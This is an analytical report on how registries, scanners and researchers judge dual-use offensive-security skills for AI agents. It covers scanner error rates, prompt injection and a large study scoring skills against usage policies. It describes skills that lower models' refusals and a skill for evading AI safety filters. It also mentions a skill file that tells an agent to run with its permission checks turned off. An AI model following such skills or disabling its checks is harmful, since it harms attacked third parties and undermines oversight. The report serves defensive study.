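# Classifying Dual-Use Offensive Security Knowledge in Instructions for AI Agents

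## Security skills for AI agents and the question of what to allow

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read and write files, and use the network. It works through a task in many steps. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. People publish skills for filling in PDF forms and reviewing code. They also publish *offensive-security skills*, which teach an agent to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

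*Penetration testing* is the lawful profession of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Criminals follow much the same steps without permission, so instructions for this work are *dual-use*, meaning the same text can serve both testers and criminals. The sites that distribute skills and the companies that run the models have to decide how to handle these instructions.

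### How an agent finds and loads a skill

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed the skill format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of metadata containing a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The rest of the file gives instructions in ordinary prose, in any layout. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

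The agent reads a skill in three stages, which Agent Skills calls discovery, activation and execution. At startup it receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or part of one). When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md, which has a recommended limit of 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files or runs the scripts only if the task calls for them. Because the agent loads this later material only when needed, the amount of text a skill can hold is "effectively unbounded", according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Someone who judges a skill at the 5,000-token limit by its name and description has therefore read about a fiftieth of the instructions and none of the scripts.

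Most people get skills from a *registry*, a public site where authors publish them and users find and install them. Examples include ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, and skills.sh. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes each listing as a record with an owner, one or more fixed versions, a changelog, download and star counts, and a scan result. Publishing is open, subject to automated checks, and installing takes one command.

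The command that installs a skill only copies a folder to a place where the agent will look, and the user approves nothing beyond the copy, as *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains. From then on, the skill can direct the agent to use any files, network access and passwords the agent already has. The skill format includes an optional field in which the skill's author lists tools, but this field works as a pre-approval. In at least one major agent, it removes confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available.

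### Malicious skills and harmful skills

Discussions of "dangerous skills" often conflate two different problems. A *malicious skill* harms the person who installs it, while the intended use of a *harmful skill* harms third parties, with the installer as the attacker. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction in *HarmfulSkillBench* and note that earlier research dealt almost entirely with malicious skills.

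Malicious skills are a familiar sort of fraud. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a software-security foundation, describes a January 2026 campaign that used 12 publisher accounts to put 1,184 of them on ClawHub. Some posed as a video summariser or a wallet tracker, and they delivered software that stole cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and browser passwords. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes a later variant in which attackers cloned skills and added credential-stealing code afterwards.

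Jiang and colleagues found one example of a harmful skill on the registry Skills.Rest. It covers several ways of cracking and guessing passwords, with worked examples for well-known tools. The installer gets what the listing promised, and the harm falls on the owners of the attacked accounts. But penetration testers routinely attack passwords with the same tools. Jiang and colleagues count a skill as harmful when its intended use breaks AI companies' usage policies, and this skill's text doesn't make clear who the intended user was.

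Most existing defences protect the person who installs a skill. None of OWASP's ten risks has a title that covers harm to third parties. Anthropic's original security advice was to install skills from trusted sources and to read the bundled files first, looking for code that might leak data. An attacker could follow this advice and still install skills to use against others.

A malicious skill has to contain a lie somewhere, which can leave a mismatch for a reviewer to find. ClawHub's audits look for such mismatches. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says the main question is "coherence", meaning whether the name, summary, requested access and actual content match what a user would reasonably expect. An honestly labelled attack skill is coherent in this sense. For example, a skill for password attacks can say so in its title, explain them in its text and declare the tools it needs.

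Looking for powerful behaviour does not help much either. Pandey and colleagues found evidence in half of 6,309 listings that the skill could run system commands. Seven in ten had at least one such elevated capability, and most of those skills had nothing to do with crime.

A security test differs from a break-in because the system's owner has permitted it. A skill file can't show whether the owner has given permission, because nobody has chosen a target when the skill is published. Some skills are recognizably harmful from their text alone, such as a workflow for faking invoices, but the problem is worst in security, where lawful and unlawful work look alike. Complaints are also a poor guide. Someone whose passwords were stolen by a skill has good reason to report it, but someone who uses a skill to attack others has little reason to complain, and the victim may never learn that the skill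 was listed.

### What an instruction adds to public knowledge

Attack techniques are largely public already, in textbooks, courses and tool manuals, and this is the usual defence of publishing them. But a textbook reader has to understand the material and then spend hours doing the work, while an agent given a skill can do the work itself. The person directing the agent may therefore need less expertise, and the attack may run faster and against more targets. Evidence so far is mixed on how much of this comes from the skill and how much from the agent.

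*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best general evidence. It tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to tools on 87 tasks, with and without expert-written skills, and scored the results automatically. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% overall, and from 29.5% to 48.4% on the seven cybersecurity tasks. Seven tasks is a small sample, and the benchmark includes defensive work such as intrusion detection, so these results don't measure attack ability in particular.

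Two of their other results matter more for deciding what to publish. First, a weaker model with skills could match a stronger one without them. In the same software, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 44.7% of tasks with skills, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% without them. Second, on three configurations, agents that first wrote their own skills scored 8 to 12 points below agents with no skills, while the experts' skills added 18 to 25 points. So a good published skill contained something those agents could not produce on request.

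*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a study of hacking specifically, provides evidence against this. It reanalysed 180 runs of one agent on 15 "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to retrieve a hidden string. The model and tools stayed the same, while the written guidance varied from 55 lines to 4,147. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts with the least guidance and 39 of 45 with the most, a gain of 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.8 to +24.6).

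Chacko and colleagues suggest that hacking tools give such quick and clear feedback that the agent learns by trial what the guidance would have told it. They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that an agent already solving 78% of the challenges had little room to improve. The two studies are compatible, since the gain that Li and colleagues measured in cybersecurity falls well within the interval. A reasonable reading is that skills help with tasks slightly too hard for a model and do little for tasks it can already do. Newer models have overtaken those used in both studies, so any given skill probably contributes less now.

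*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a novice breached 14 companies by prompting two coding agents. If the prompts were vague, most of the expertise must have come from somewhere other than the attacker, probably the agents. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an agent built from public components that won a contest against student teams, and warns of "autonomous offense at machine speed".

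Anthropic's security researchers mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They concluded that the most dangerous attackers stood out for using an agent to orchestrate the attack, not for the number of techniques they used. If that holds generally, a skill that chains many steps into one campaign is more worrying than a skill that explains a single technique, even one that sounds alarming.

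Unlike a textbook on the user's shelf, a skill can also change whether the model agrees to help. When Jiang and colleagues gave six models harmful requests, the average harm score of the replies rose from 0.27 without a relevant skill to 0.47 with one (higher is worse). The models only wrote plans and did not carry them out.

### Five tests

Lawmakers and regulators dealt with dual-use goods and knowledge long before AI agents existed. Their rules depend on five different facts, and many arguments about whether to "allow" something are about which of those facts should count.

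| Test | What the decision turns on | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design test | What the maker built the item to do | A card skimmer fits over the slot of a cash machine and copies cards. It fails; a shop's card reader passes. |
| Intent test | The use that the maker or distributor has in mind | A hardware shop sells crowbars and passes. A trader who advertises the same crowbar for opening other people's sheds fails. |
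| End-use test | What a particular recipient will do with the item | A farm supplier asks what a very large order of fertiliser is for. |
| End-user test | Who the recipient is | A wholesaler sells lock-opening tools only to registered locksmiths. |
| Effects test | What harm the item could foreseeably enable, whatever anyone intends | A town bans fireworks during a drought, since a birthday rocket can start a fire too. |

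The tests need different kinds of evidence, and registries and AI companies don't have the same kinds. A registry has the file and the publisher's account, from which it can judge design, guess at intent and estimate effects. It can't meaningfully apply an end-use test because it doesn't see how the file is used. An AI company sees the request as it arrives and knows something about the customer, but it usually has to take the customer's word that the target's owner gave permission.

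Each test also has an obvious weakness when applied to skills. A design test may not separate an attacker's tool from a tester's, because the two can have the same design. Careful wording can get a skill past an intent test, since anyone can add the line "for authorised use only". An effects test, strictly applied, would rule out the textbook along with the skill. End-use tests depend on honest answers, and end-user tests favour people with certificates over the self-taught.

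Real rules tend to mix these criteria. Under OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, ClawHub refuses content "whose main purpose is abuse", which falls somewhere between design and intent. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals wider access to its models. It combines an identity check (end user) with a requirement that in-house attack teams get advance approval for each test from someone with authority over the systems (end use).

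### Two errors, and the decisions open to each party

Anyone who screens skills can wrongly allow one that someone then uses for crime, or wrongly block a defender. *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft* (Hopper, 2026) introduced a library of skills for security research and tradecraft that SpecterOps, a security firm that sells penetration tests, has openly published. A registry that banned all attack instructions would have to reject this library. With the same evidence, a stricter threshold allows fewer skills that are used for crime but blocks more defenders, so reducing both errors requires better evidence.

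Wrongly allowing a tool is a more visible error than wrongly blocking one. A break-in has a victim and may make the news. When a tester can't get a tool, a flaw goes unfound, and if a criminal exploits it two years later, nobody traces the loss back to the moderation decision.

The *chilling effect* is even harder to see. It occurs when people abandon, delay or move lawful work because they fear that a rule might cover it. If an author deletes a draft skill rather than risk a ban, the registry has no record of it. Counting wrongly removed listings will therefore understate the harm from a vague rule, perhaps by a lot.

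A registry has four broad options.

- It can **list** the skill like any other.
- It can **label** it. ClawHub marks releases Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, although these labels mainly concern the danger to the installer.
- It can **restrict** access. GitHub, the code-hosting site, allows dual-use security content, and in rare cases of widespread abuse it puts a specific item behind a login.
- It can **remove** the skill. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* provides for hiding or revoking listings and banning accounts, and moderators can lift a hold once they confirm a false positive.

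Taking down a skill has limited effect because a skill is a folder of text, and anyone who kept a copy can install it by hand or post it elsewhere. Removal mostly stops people who would have found the skill by browsing, including casual criminals and junior defenders.

An AI company decides later, when a skill is used, and its decision covers any skill a customer loads, wherever it came from. It can help, ask for verification, or refuse. The decision applies only to the company's own models, so a refused user can take the same folder to another company's model. Verification replaces some refusals with delays, which are also a burden. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its penetration-testing tier within two weeks, but in October 2026 high demand was making reviews take longer. Approved users could still be blocked from doing work the program allows.

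## Security scanners and a public library of offensive-security skills

Safety, which sells security scanning to software teams, ran its malware detector over the most popular entries on two registries in 2026. One of the most heavily flagged was antigravity-awesome-skills, a collection on skills.sh with 4,517 installs. It holds dozens of offensive-security skills, including instructions for gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine, generating attack code, planting login keys and reaching credentials held by a cloud service. Aguirre, who read the files for Safety, reports in *AI Agent Skills* that the guidance works and that an agent can follow it step by step.

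Aguirre still concluded that the collection was not malicious. He found no hidden payload and no connection back to an attacker's server, and the author was publishing openly. His main worry was that a developer might load the collection without reading it, because the agent might then try to escalate its privileges on the developer's own computer. One file even contains an instruction for the agent to run with its permission checks turned off. Aguirre recommends vetting skills before installation, which would protect that developer but not the target of a deliberate attack.

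The scan covered 238 entries (150 skills from ClawHub and 88 repositories from skills.sh) containing roughly 46,000 files. Aguirre added rules for two threats specific to skills: *prompt injection*, which is text that hijacks an agent by posing as instructions, and instructions to send secrets to an outside address. A language model then reviewed the flagged entries, and people read whatever remained. The detector flagged 67 entries (28%), and Safety confirmed none of them as malicious.

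An early version of the rules wrongly flagged about 30 ClawHub skills for stealing credentials, when each was sending a key to the legitimate service that had issued it. Another skill, for managing an agent's email, set off the prompt-injection rule because its author had quoted an attack to warn users about it. Aguirre reports that the language-model review cut false positives to under 5%, but doesn't give the counts behind that figure. Safety has a commercial interest in finding malware, so its report of finding none is easier to believe. That interest is also a reason to discount the article's prediction that something bad will "most certainly" turn up.

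### How scanners reach a verdict

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) examined the source code of six scanners, including four that registries use. The scanners fall into three broad designs.

A *rule-based* scanner searches the files for known patterns, such as code that runs system commands or reads a password store. Each match has a severity, and a formula turns the matches into a verdict. ClawHub's own static engine works this way and takes about a twentieth of a second per skill. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate program that scores a skill on dangerous keywords, statistically odd content, data flowing from a secret to the network, unusual combinations of software libraries, and mismatches between declared and actual capabilities. The program adds these up, with the most weight on data flow, to get a risk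 score from 0 to 100, and flags any skill that scores 25 or more.

Scanners that use a *language model* send it the skill's text and ask for a list of findings, each with a category and a severity. Detection results depend heavily on how the scanner combines these findings with those from its rules. Cisco's skill-scanner keeps every rule match, and the model can only add findings or raise their severity. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding a model raised the share of malicious skills the scanner caught from 36% to at least 88%, and the share of benign skills it flagged from 12% to about 17%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector has the model review all the findings and drop those it can't confirm. Its false-positive rate fell from 17% to 7% with one model and rose to 22% with another.

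An *agentic* scanner gives a model tools for opening and searching files and lets it investigate. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard first gathers context, then compares the behavior described in SKILL.md with what the code does, and finally reviews its findings. It starts from a score of 100 and subtracts points for each problem that remains after this review. Another agentic scanner, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that a coding agent follows to audit other skills.

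Some systems also run the skill. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had an agent run each skill in an isolated container. The agent skipped unsafe actions and recorded what the skill's instructions called for. A second set of agents then assessed this evidence together with the skill's text. In testing, the full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner caught 73 and wrongly flagged 33 in its default form. With a small language model added, it caught 68 and wrongly flagged 40.

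The full system used a much larger model than Cisco's scanner did, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the container helped. A more informative comparison is with the same model reading only the skill's text, which caught 54 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 benign ones. Even the full system made some odd mistakes, such as calling a literature-search skill malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100, although one finding in the same report described the suspicious installation command as a benign setup step.

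Running a skill helps reveal behavior its author has hidden, but it helps much less with a skill that openly attacks passwords, because the run only confirms what was already clear. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, when they screened 98,380 skills from two registries. Pattern matching left 4,287 candidates, and 762 of those did something suspicious when run. Two researchers read the logs and code for all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were benign tools with security functions, including penetration-testing utilities.

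### Which skills attract flags

A larger scan that used only rules showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues scored 138,133 skills and flagged 2,414 (1.75%). When they read the highest-scoring skills, they found mostly legitimate security tools, such as penetration-testing skills and antivirus scanners, which have to mention dangerous operations to do their job. The scan covered only the SKILL.md text, so it may have missed malicious code in bundled scripts.

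Chen and colleagues suggest that a registry could automatically block skills scoring above about 45 and send flagged skills with lower scores to a language model for review. But their own evidence shows security tools at the top of the ranking, so the automatic block would mainly reject these tools without review, even though they most need a careful reading.

Scanners also disagree about which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged just over half the skills. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged just 0.69% of the full set. Several of the researchers work for OpenClaw, which runs ClawHub, or for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, so they had little reason to exaggerate the disagreement.

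Much of the disagreement between the scanners arises because they examine different things. VirusTotal pools the results of around 70 antivirus engines on the bundled files. A static scanner searches for risky code and text patterns, while SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would allow an agent to do. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawHub rated suspicious but only 6.8% of the 206 it rated malicious. VirusTotal flagged 12.7% of the suspicious skills and 72.8% of the malicious ones. An offensive-security skill written entirely in prose contains little that an antivirus engine can detect, but SkillSpector may well flag it as risky.

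The ratings in that comparison are ClawHub's own automated verdicts. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) instead checked the scanners against human judgement. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then resolved their disagreements. A "flag" meant any definite concern worth a human look, which is a lower bar than malice. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the annotators thought deserved a flag. The annotators would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

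ClawHub's "malicious" label can cover both skills that attack the person who installs them and skills that help that person harm others. ClawHub gave the label to a browser-automation skill that openly advertised ways around websites' bot detection, which looks like the second kind. Koc and colleagues note that the installer need not be the victim, and they compare the skill to the "potentially unwanted" programs that antivirus companies list separately from malware. A user who sees only the label can't tell which kind of skill it is.

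Milder labels have the same problem. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *conducting-full-scope-red-team-engagement* (2026), a scan report on a skill for simulating a complete attack on an organisation, gives a verdict of "Warn" with medium risk. Three of its four reasons describe what the skill openly offers, such as tools for stealing credentials and methods for simulating data theft. The fourth is a possible danger to whoever installs the skill, because its planning script accepts outside text without checking it for injected instructions. The label doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of risk.

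### Reading a skill in its repository

Many skills are part of a larger software project, and behavior that looks alarming in a skill can make sense in the context of that project. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested how often this context clears up a suspicion. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairings of a skill with its repository, using only skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged. For the 2,887 they could evaluate, a model compared the skill with the project's documentation and a few of its code files. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The check cost about a cent per skill.

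This is good evidence that most of these skills flagged as malware are false positives, but weaker evidence that the skills are safe. Two reviewers checked a random 20 of the flagged repositories and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign, but a sample that small is compatible with up to about 15% being malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could build a respectable-looking repository.

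For offensive-security skills, the definition of "suspicious" matters more than the sample size. A pairing counted only if the repository looked suspicious and the model had not categorised it as a security tool. The antigravity collection would presumably pass, because its attack skills match the repository's description. In effect, the definition judges intent by the publisher's own description, which a criminal can write as easily as a penetration tester.

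### A grid of intent and harm

Yang and colleagues' November 2026 study is the most thorough test of these scanners so far. They first checked other researchers' labels, because some skills labelled malicious were only badly written or ambiguous. They sorted skills by *intent*, meaning whether someone designed the skill to compromise its user, and by *harm*, meaning whether its behaviour can cause damage, whatever the intent.

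| Intent towards the user | Harmful behaviour | No harmful behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

A skill that tells an agent to steal its user's passwords is malicious. One with unexplained hidden text is suspicious. A risky skill has a legitimate purpose but could still do damage.

The grid accounts for intent only towards the user. Suppose one person writes a password-attack skill for licensed testers, another writes one for criminals who break into online accounts, and both describe their skills honestly. Neither writer wants to compromise the user, so the grid puts both skills in the same box. That box is "risky" because both skills can cause damage, or "benign" if "damage" means only damage to the user.

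Yang and colleagues then left the risky and suspicious skills out of their tests because the scanners don't explicitly distinguish those categories. That was reasonable for measuring malware detection, but it probably removed many dual-use cases. They re-examined 350 distinct skills from public registries that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. They upheld the label for 243 and judged 53 benign, which leaves 54 (15%) that they excluded as risky or suspicious. They didn't re-examine the artificial skills in their test set, so some dual-use material may remain there.

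Those 350 included the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. Yang and colleagues upheld only 95 of those labels and judged 34 of the skills benign. The registries had removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them, and the team had cited the removals as independent support for its labels. If the later review is right, registries took down dozens of skills that were not malicious. Maintainers may defer to reports from security researchers, so a removal is weak evidence about what a skill was for.

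### Error rates and their causes

The datasets listed in the November study total 1,477 skills, of which 886 are malicious and 591 benign, and the results use the same totals. The abstract gives the sample as 1,147, probably a misprint. The table below shows one configuration of each scanner. Scanners that need a language model used Qwen3.6, an open-weight model.

| Scanner | Design | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
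| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's static engine | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and language model | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and language model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agentic | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Agentic | 7.0% | 6.3% |

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. When skill-vetter ran on GPT-5.4 instead, it flagged 30.8% of benign skills and caught only slightly more malicious ones. Results also varied between repeated scans of the same skills. Across three runs on the hardest dataset, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts for 64% of skills and skill-scanner for 16%. A skill that fails may therefore pass if its author resubmits it unchanged. Unpredictable verdicts may also discourage people from publishing, though none of these studies looked for that effect.

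To find out why scanners flag harmless skills, Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings behind wrong verdicts. The largest group, at 36%, concerned access to credentials or local data. Nearly half of these involved ordinary use of a service, such as a phone-call skill that sent its key back to the company that issued it. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might be able to exploit. In almost half of those, the scanner had misread text or code, such as by treating a documentation example as a live operation. Mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour made up 12%. Only 3% arose because the content clashed with the model's own safety policies.

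An offensive-security skill is likely to trigger several of these warnings at once because it handles credentials, contains example attack code and includes instructions to download outside tools. A scanner that treats such features as signs of malware will wrongly flag penetration testers' skills more often than spreadsheet skills.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by rewriting skill-vetter's instructions. They added that test payloads, exploit examples and scanners "are not attacks by themselves", and that the auditing agent needs evidence that a skill directs an attack beyond authorised testing or its intended task before rejecting the skill because of them. This and similar clarifications cut the average number of benign skills that GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged on one dataset from 66 to 9 out of 150. Detection of malicious skills improved in some settings and got slightly worse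 in others.

That is an improvement for penetration testers, but it also means that a scanner will pass openly written attack skills more reliably as it gets better at finding malware. The new instructions refer to authorised testing, but the auditing agent can't confirm from the files that the testing is authorised.

### Why most flags are wrong

Because malicious skills are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, or about 160 in every 100,000. Suppose a registry of 100,000 skills has that many and runs skill-scanner, with the error rates in the table.

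- The scanner misses 4.9% of the 160 malicious skills, so it catches about **152**.
- It flags 17.8% of the other 99,840 skills, or about **17,772**.
- Of the 17,924 flags in total, 152 are correct, which is **0.85%**, or roughly one in 118.

The exact figure depends on several assumptions, starting with the number of malicious skills. Liu and colleagues call their count a lower bound, partly because some attacks may not start within the 60 seconds they allowed for each test. If malicious skills were ten times as common, about 8% of flags would be correct. If only the 95 cases that Yang and colleagues upheld were real, the share would fall to about 0.5%.

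The calculation also assumes that the scanner performs as well on a live registry as on the test set, where 60% of skills were malicious and most came from artificial benchmarks. It treats every non-malicious skill like the study's benign ones, which probably overstates the scanner's performance, because a live registry also contains the risky and suspicious skills that the study left out. SkillSpector's results on ClawHub suggest how large the difference could be. It recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills in data that Yang and colleagues collected from the registry, compared with the 7% of benign skills it flagged in their test.

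A better scanner helps, but most of its flags could still be wrong. With skill-vetter's error rates, about 2.3% of flags would be correct. ClawHub's static engine flagged none of the 591 benign skills, but a sample that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag around 500 skills while catching 12 malicious ones.

The same arithmetic explains why Safety's scan found no malicious skills. At a rate of 160 per 100,000, a random set of 238 skills would contain 0.4 malicious ones on average, so even a perfect scanner would most likely have found none.

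A flag is therefore a reason for someone to read the skill. At five minutes each, reading all 17,924 flagged skills would take about 1,500 hours, which is feasible for a large company but hard for a volunteer-run registry. Blocking them all would take less work, but it would remove more than 17,000 legitimate skills, probably including a disproportionate number of security tools, to stop 152 that attack the people who install them. It would only accidentally stop skills written for attacking other people.

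## A study of 98,440 skills judged by their intended use

Malware scanners check whether a skill endangers the person who installs it. In April 2026, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research institute for information security, published the first large count of skills that endanger other people. They collected 26,629 skills from ClawHub and 71,811 from Skills.Rest, a directory whose entries mostly link to files on GitHub. They defined a skill as harmful if its intended use breaks AI companies' usage policies, and classified 4,858 of the 98,440 skills (4.93%) as harmful. Cyber attacks were the largest category, with 1,134 skills.

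That figure is probably the closest thing to a full count of attack skills on these registries. It can't separate criminals' skills from penetration testers', mainly because of what the researchers showed the model that judged them.

### How the study scored a skill

Jiang and colleagues merged the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI into 21 categories in two tiers. Fourteen categories are prohibited outright: illegal activity, attacks on critical infrastructure, cyber attacks, weapons, violence and hate, privacy violations, child exploitation, psychologically harmful content, misinformation, election interference, surveillance and censorship, fraud, platform abuse, and sexual content.

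The other seven are "high-risk" and cover legal, medical and financial advice, decisions about insurance, decisions about jobs and housing, academic assessment, and media that an AI publishes automatically. The policies allow AI to help with these if a qualified person reviews the output and the user discloses that AI was involved. A skill in this tier counts as harmful if it gives the advice without either safeguard.

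The scoring had four steps.

1. The judging model, GPT-5.4-Mini, received a table describing the 21 categories, followed by the skill's name, description and section headings. It saw neither the text under those headings nor any scripts.
2. The model named each category that the skill's intended use violated and gave each one a risk score from 0 to 1.
3. The researchers ran this three times per skill and averaged the scores within each category.
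4. They took the highest of the category averages as the skill's overall score, and counted the skill as harmful if that exceeded 0.60.

Suppose a password-attack skill scores 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 for cyber attacks, and 0.3, 0.0 and 0.3 for fraud. The averages are 0.9 and 0.2, and the overall score is the highest average, 0.9. A high score in any one of the 21 categories is therefore enough for a skill to exceed the threshold.

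To choose the threshold, two people read 500 skills, this time including the full SKILL.md, and labelled each one harmful or not. They agreed on 93% before discussing the rest. The table compares some possible thresholds with these labels.

| Threshold | Precision (share of flagged skills that were harmful) | Recall (share of harmful skills that were flagged) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 65% | 100% |
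| 0.60 | 74% | 92% |
| 0.70 | 82% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 83% | 51% |
| 0.90 | 89% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 15% |

Jiang and colleagues chose 0.60 because it gave the best F1 score, a standard way of combining precision and recall, at 0.82.

### How accurate the 4.93% is

A precision of 74% means that about a quarter of the flagged skills weren't harmful even by the study's own definition. If the same rate holds for all 4,858 flagged skills, roughly 1,260 of them weren't harmful, and the harmful share would drop to about 3.7%.

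The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the 500 test skills came in equal numbers from each band of scores (50 from 0.50 to 0.55, 50 from 0.55 to 0.60, and so on), and the registries' skills may not be spread so evenly. The published percentages imply that only about four in ten of the test skills scoring between 0.60 and 0.65 were harmful. If many of the 4,858 skills score just above the threshold, precision across the registries is lower than 74%.

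Recall at a threshold of 0.50 is 100% only because every test skill had scored at least 0.50, so it doesn't show how many harmful skills the scoring missed. Nobody checked the skills that scored lower, which are presumably most of the 93,582 that the study didn't flag. If 1% of those unflagged skills were harmful, the scoring would have missed more than 900 and recall would fall to around three quarters.

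The F1 score has a similar problem. About 65% of the 500 test skills were harmful, so calling all of them harmful would have scored 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the chosen threshold. The model had already flagged these skills as suspicious, which makes them harder to sort than a random sample. But the score is weak evidence of accuracy across a whole registry.

The study's definition of "harmful" is also broad. About a third of the 4,858 harmful skills (1,683) fall only in the high-risk tier. One of them calculates the expected mortality of intensive-care patients using a published scoring system. Jiang and colleagues describe it as professionally written and free of malicious intent, but count it as harmful because it doesn't require a clinician's review. Without this tier, the harmful share is 3.2%.

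Some labels are hard to defend even by the taxonomy's own definitions. The academic-assessment category covers companies that run standardised exams and agencies that certify schools, but its representative example, which scored 0.71, is a teacher's toolkit for lesson planning, activities and grading criteria.

Showing the judging model only headings also hurts the accuracy of the high-risk tier most. The body of a medical skill could include an instruction to have a doctor check every result, and the model would not have seen it.

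### Cyber attacks and penetration testing

The same problem arises with authorisation. An attack skill might tell the agent to stop unless the user has written permission from the system's owner, but the judging model would receive that instruction only if the author had included it in the description or a heading.

This omission matters because the study's definition of "cyber attacks" depends partly on permission and purpose. Its appendix lists eight kinds of activity in the category. Three depend on permission: finding or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner", gaining unauthorised access, and making tools for unauthorised interception or monitoring. A fourth, making automated tools to compromise many systems, requires a malicious purpose.

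The remaining four categories, which have no such condition, are creating malware, building tools for denial-of-service attacks or botnets, building hidden tools for lasting access, and bypassing security controls. Penetration testers routinely bypass security controls with the owner's permission, but the category as written makes no exception for them.

Half of the category uses an end-use or intent test, and the other half uses something closer to a design test. The judging model had evidence only for the design test. For example, it had evidence that a skill attacks web applications, but none about whether their owners had agreed.

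The study's example of the category is a skill on Skills.Rest that scored 0.99. Its description begins "Automates SQL injection testing", then adds exploitation. SQL injection is a common flaw that lets an outsider pass commands to a website's database, and testing for it is a routine part of security assessments.

A registry therefore couldn't avoid flagging legitimate penetration-testing skills by raising the threshold. The score measures how closely a skill matches the policy's description of an attack, and a legitimate testing skill can match it almost perfectly. Even at a threshold of 0.95, which would miss 85% of the harmful skills in the test set, this skill would still be flagged.

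The human labels don't solve the problem either, because the two annotators read the whole SKILL.md but applied the same taxonomy. A "correct" label means only that both thought the text broke the policy. Jiang and colleagues also report precision only for all 21 categories combined, so there is no separate error rate for the figure of 1,134.

When Xiong and Zhang checked ClawHub's scanners, they gave their annotators different instructions. Sensitive capability alone did not justify a flag, and a skill could pass if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate. A clearly labelled testing skill with an authorisation step would have a decent chance of passing under those instructions, but a much smaller one under a rule that treats bypassing security controls as a violation in itself.

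Jiang and colleagues also withheld publishers' names from the judging model to avoid bias. This is sensible for a measurement, since a famous name shouldn't excuse a harmful skill, but it removes the only evidence a registry has about the people behind a skill. If a security firm published eighty attack skills for other security professionals, this method would record the firm as a prolific source of harmful skills.

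The study's harm scores come from a test on 200 harmful skills. The researchers wrote 62 of these because the registries had too few examples in some categories. Models refused less when a harmful task came through an installed skill, which raised the average harm score from 0.27 to 0.47. The average reached 0.76 when the user's request didn't state the harmful task.

These scores are ambiguous because the labels are. If a model helps with a web-testing skill, its harm score goes up whether the user is testing a site or attacking it. When the user stated the task and the skill was loaded, cyber attacks had the highest average harm score of any prohibited category, at 0.65, although this average covers only ten skills. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models miss the harm in such skills because the text reads like routine technical work, but some of these skills may in fact be routine technical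 work.

Another prohibited skill, which covers ways around AI safety filters, may also have been written for testers. GPT-4o's plan for using it ended with a report through responsible-disclosure channels. The model may have added that step itself, but a skill written for testers would be likely to include it.

### Differences between the two registries

The overall rate was 8.84% on ClawHub and 3.49% on Skills.Rest. Both registries say they screen submissions, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that platform design matters more than moderation. They didn't test that conclusion, and the gap between the registries varies by category. The table gives rates for the four largest prohibited categories, calculated from the study's counts.

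| Category | ClawHub, per 1,000 skills | Skills.Rest, per 1,000 skills |
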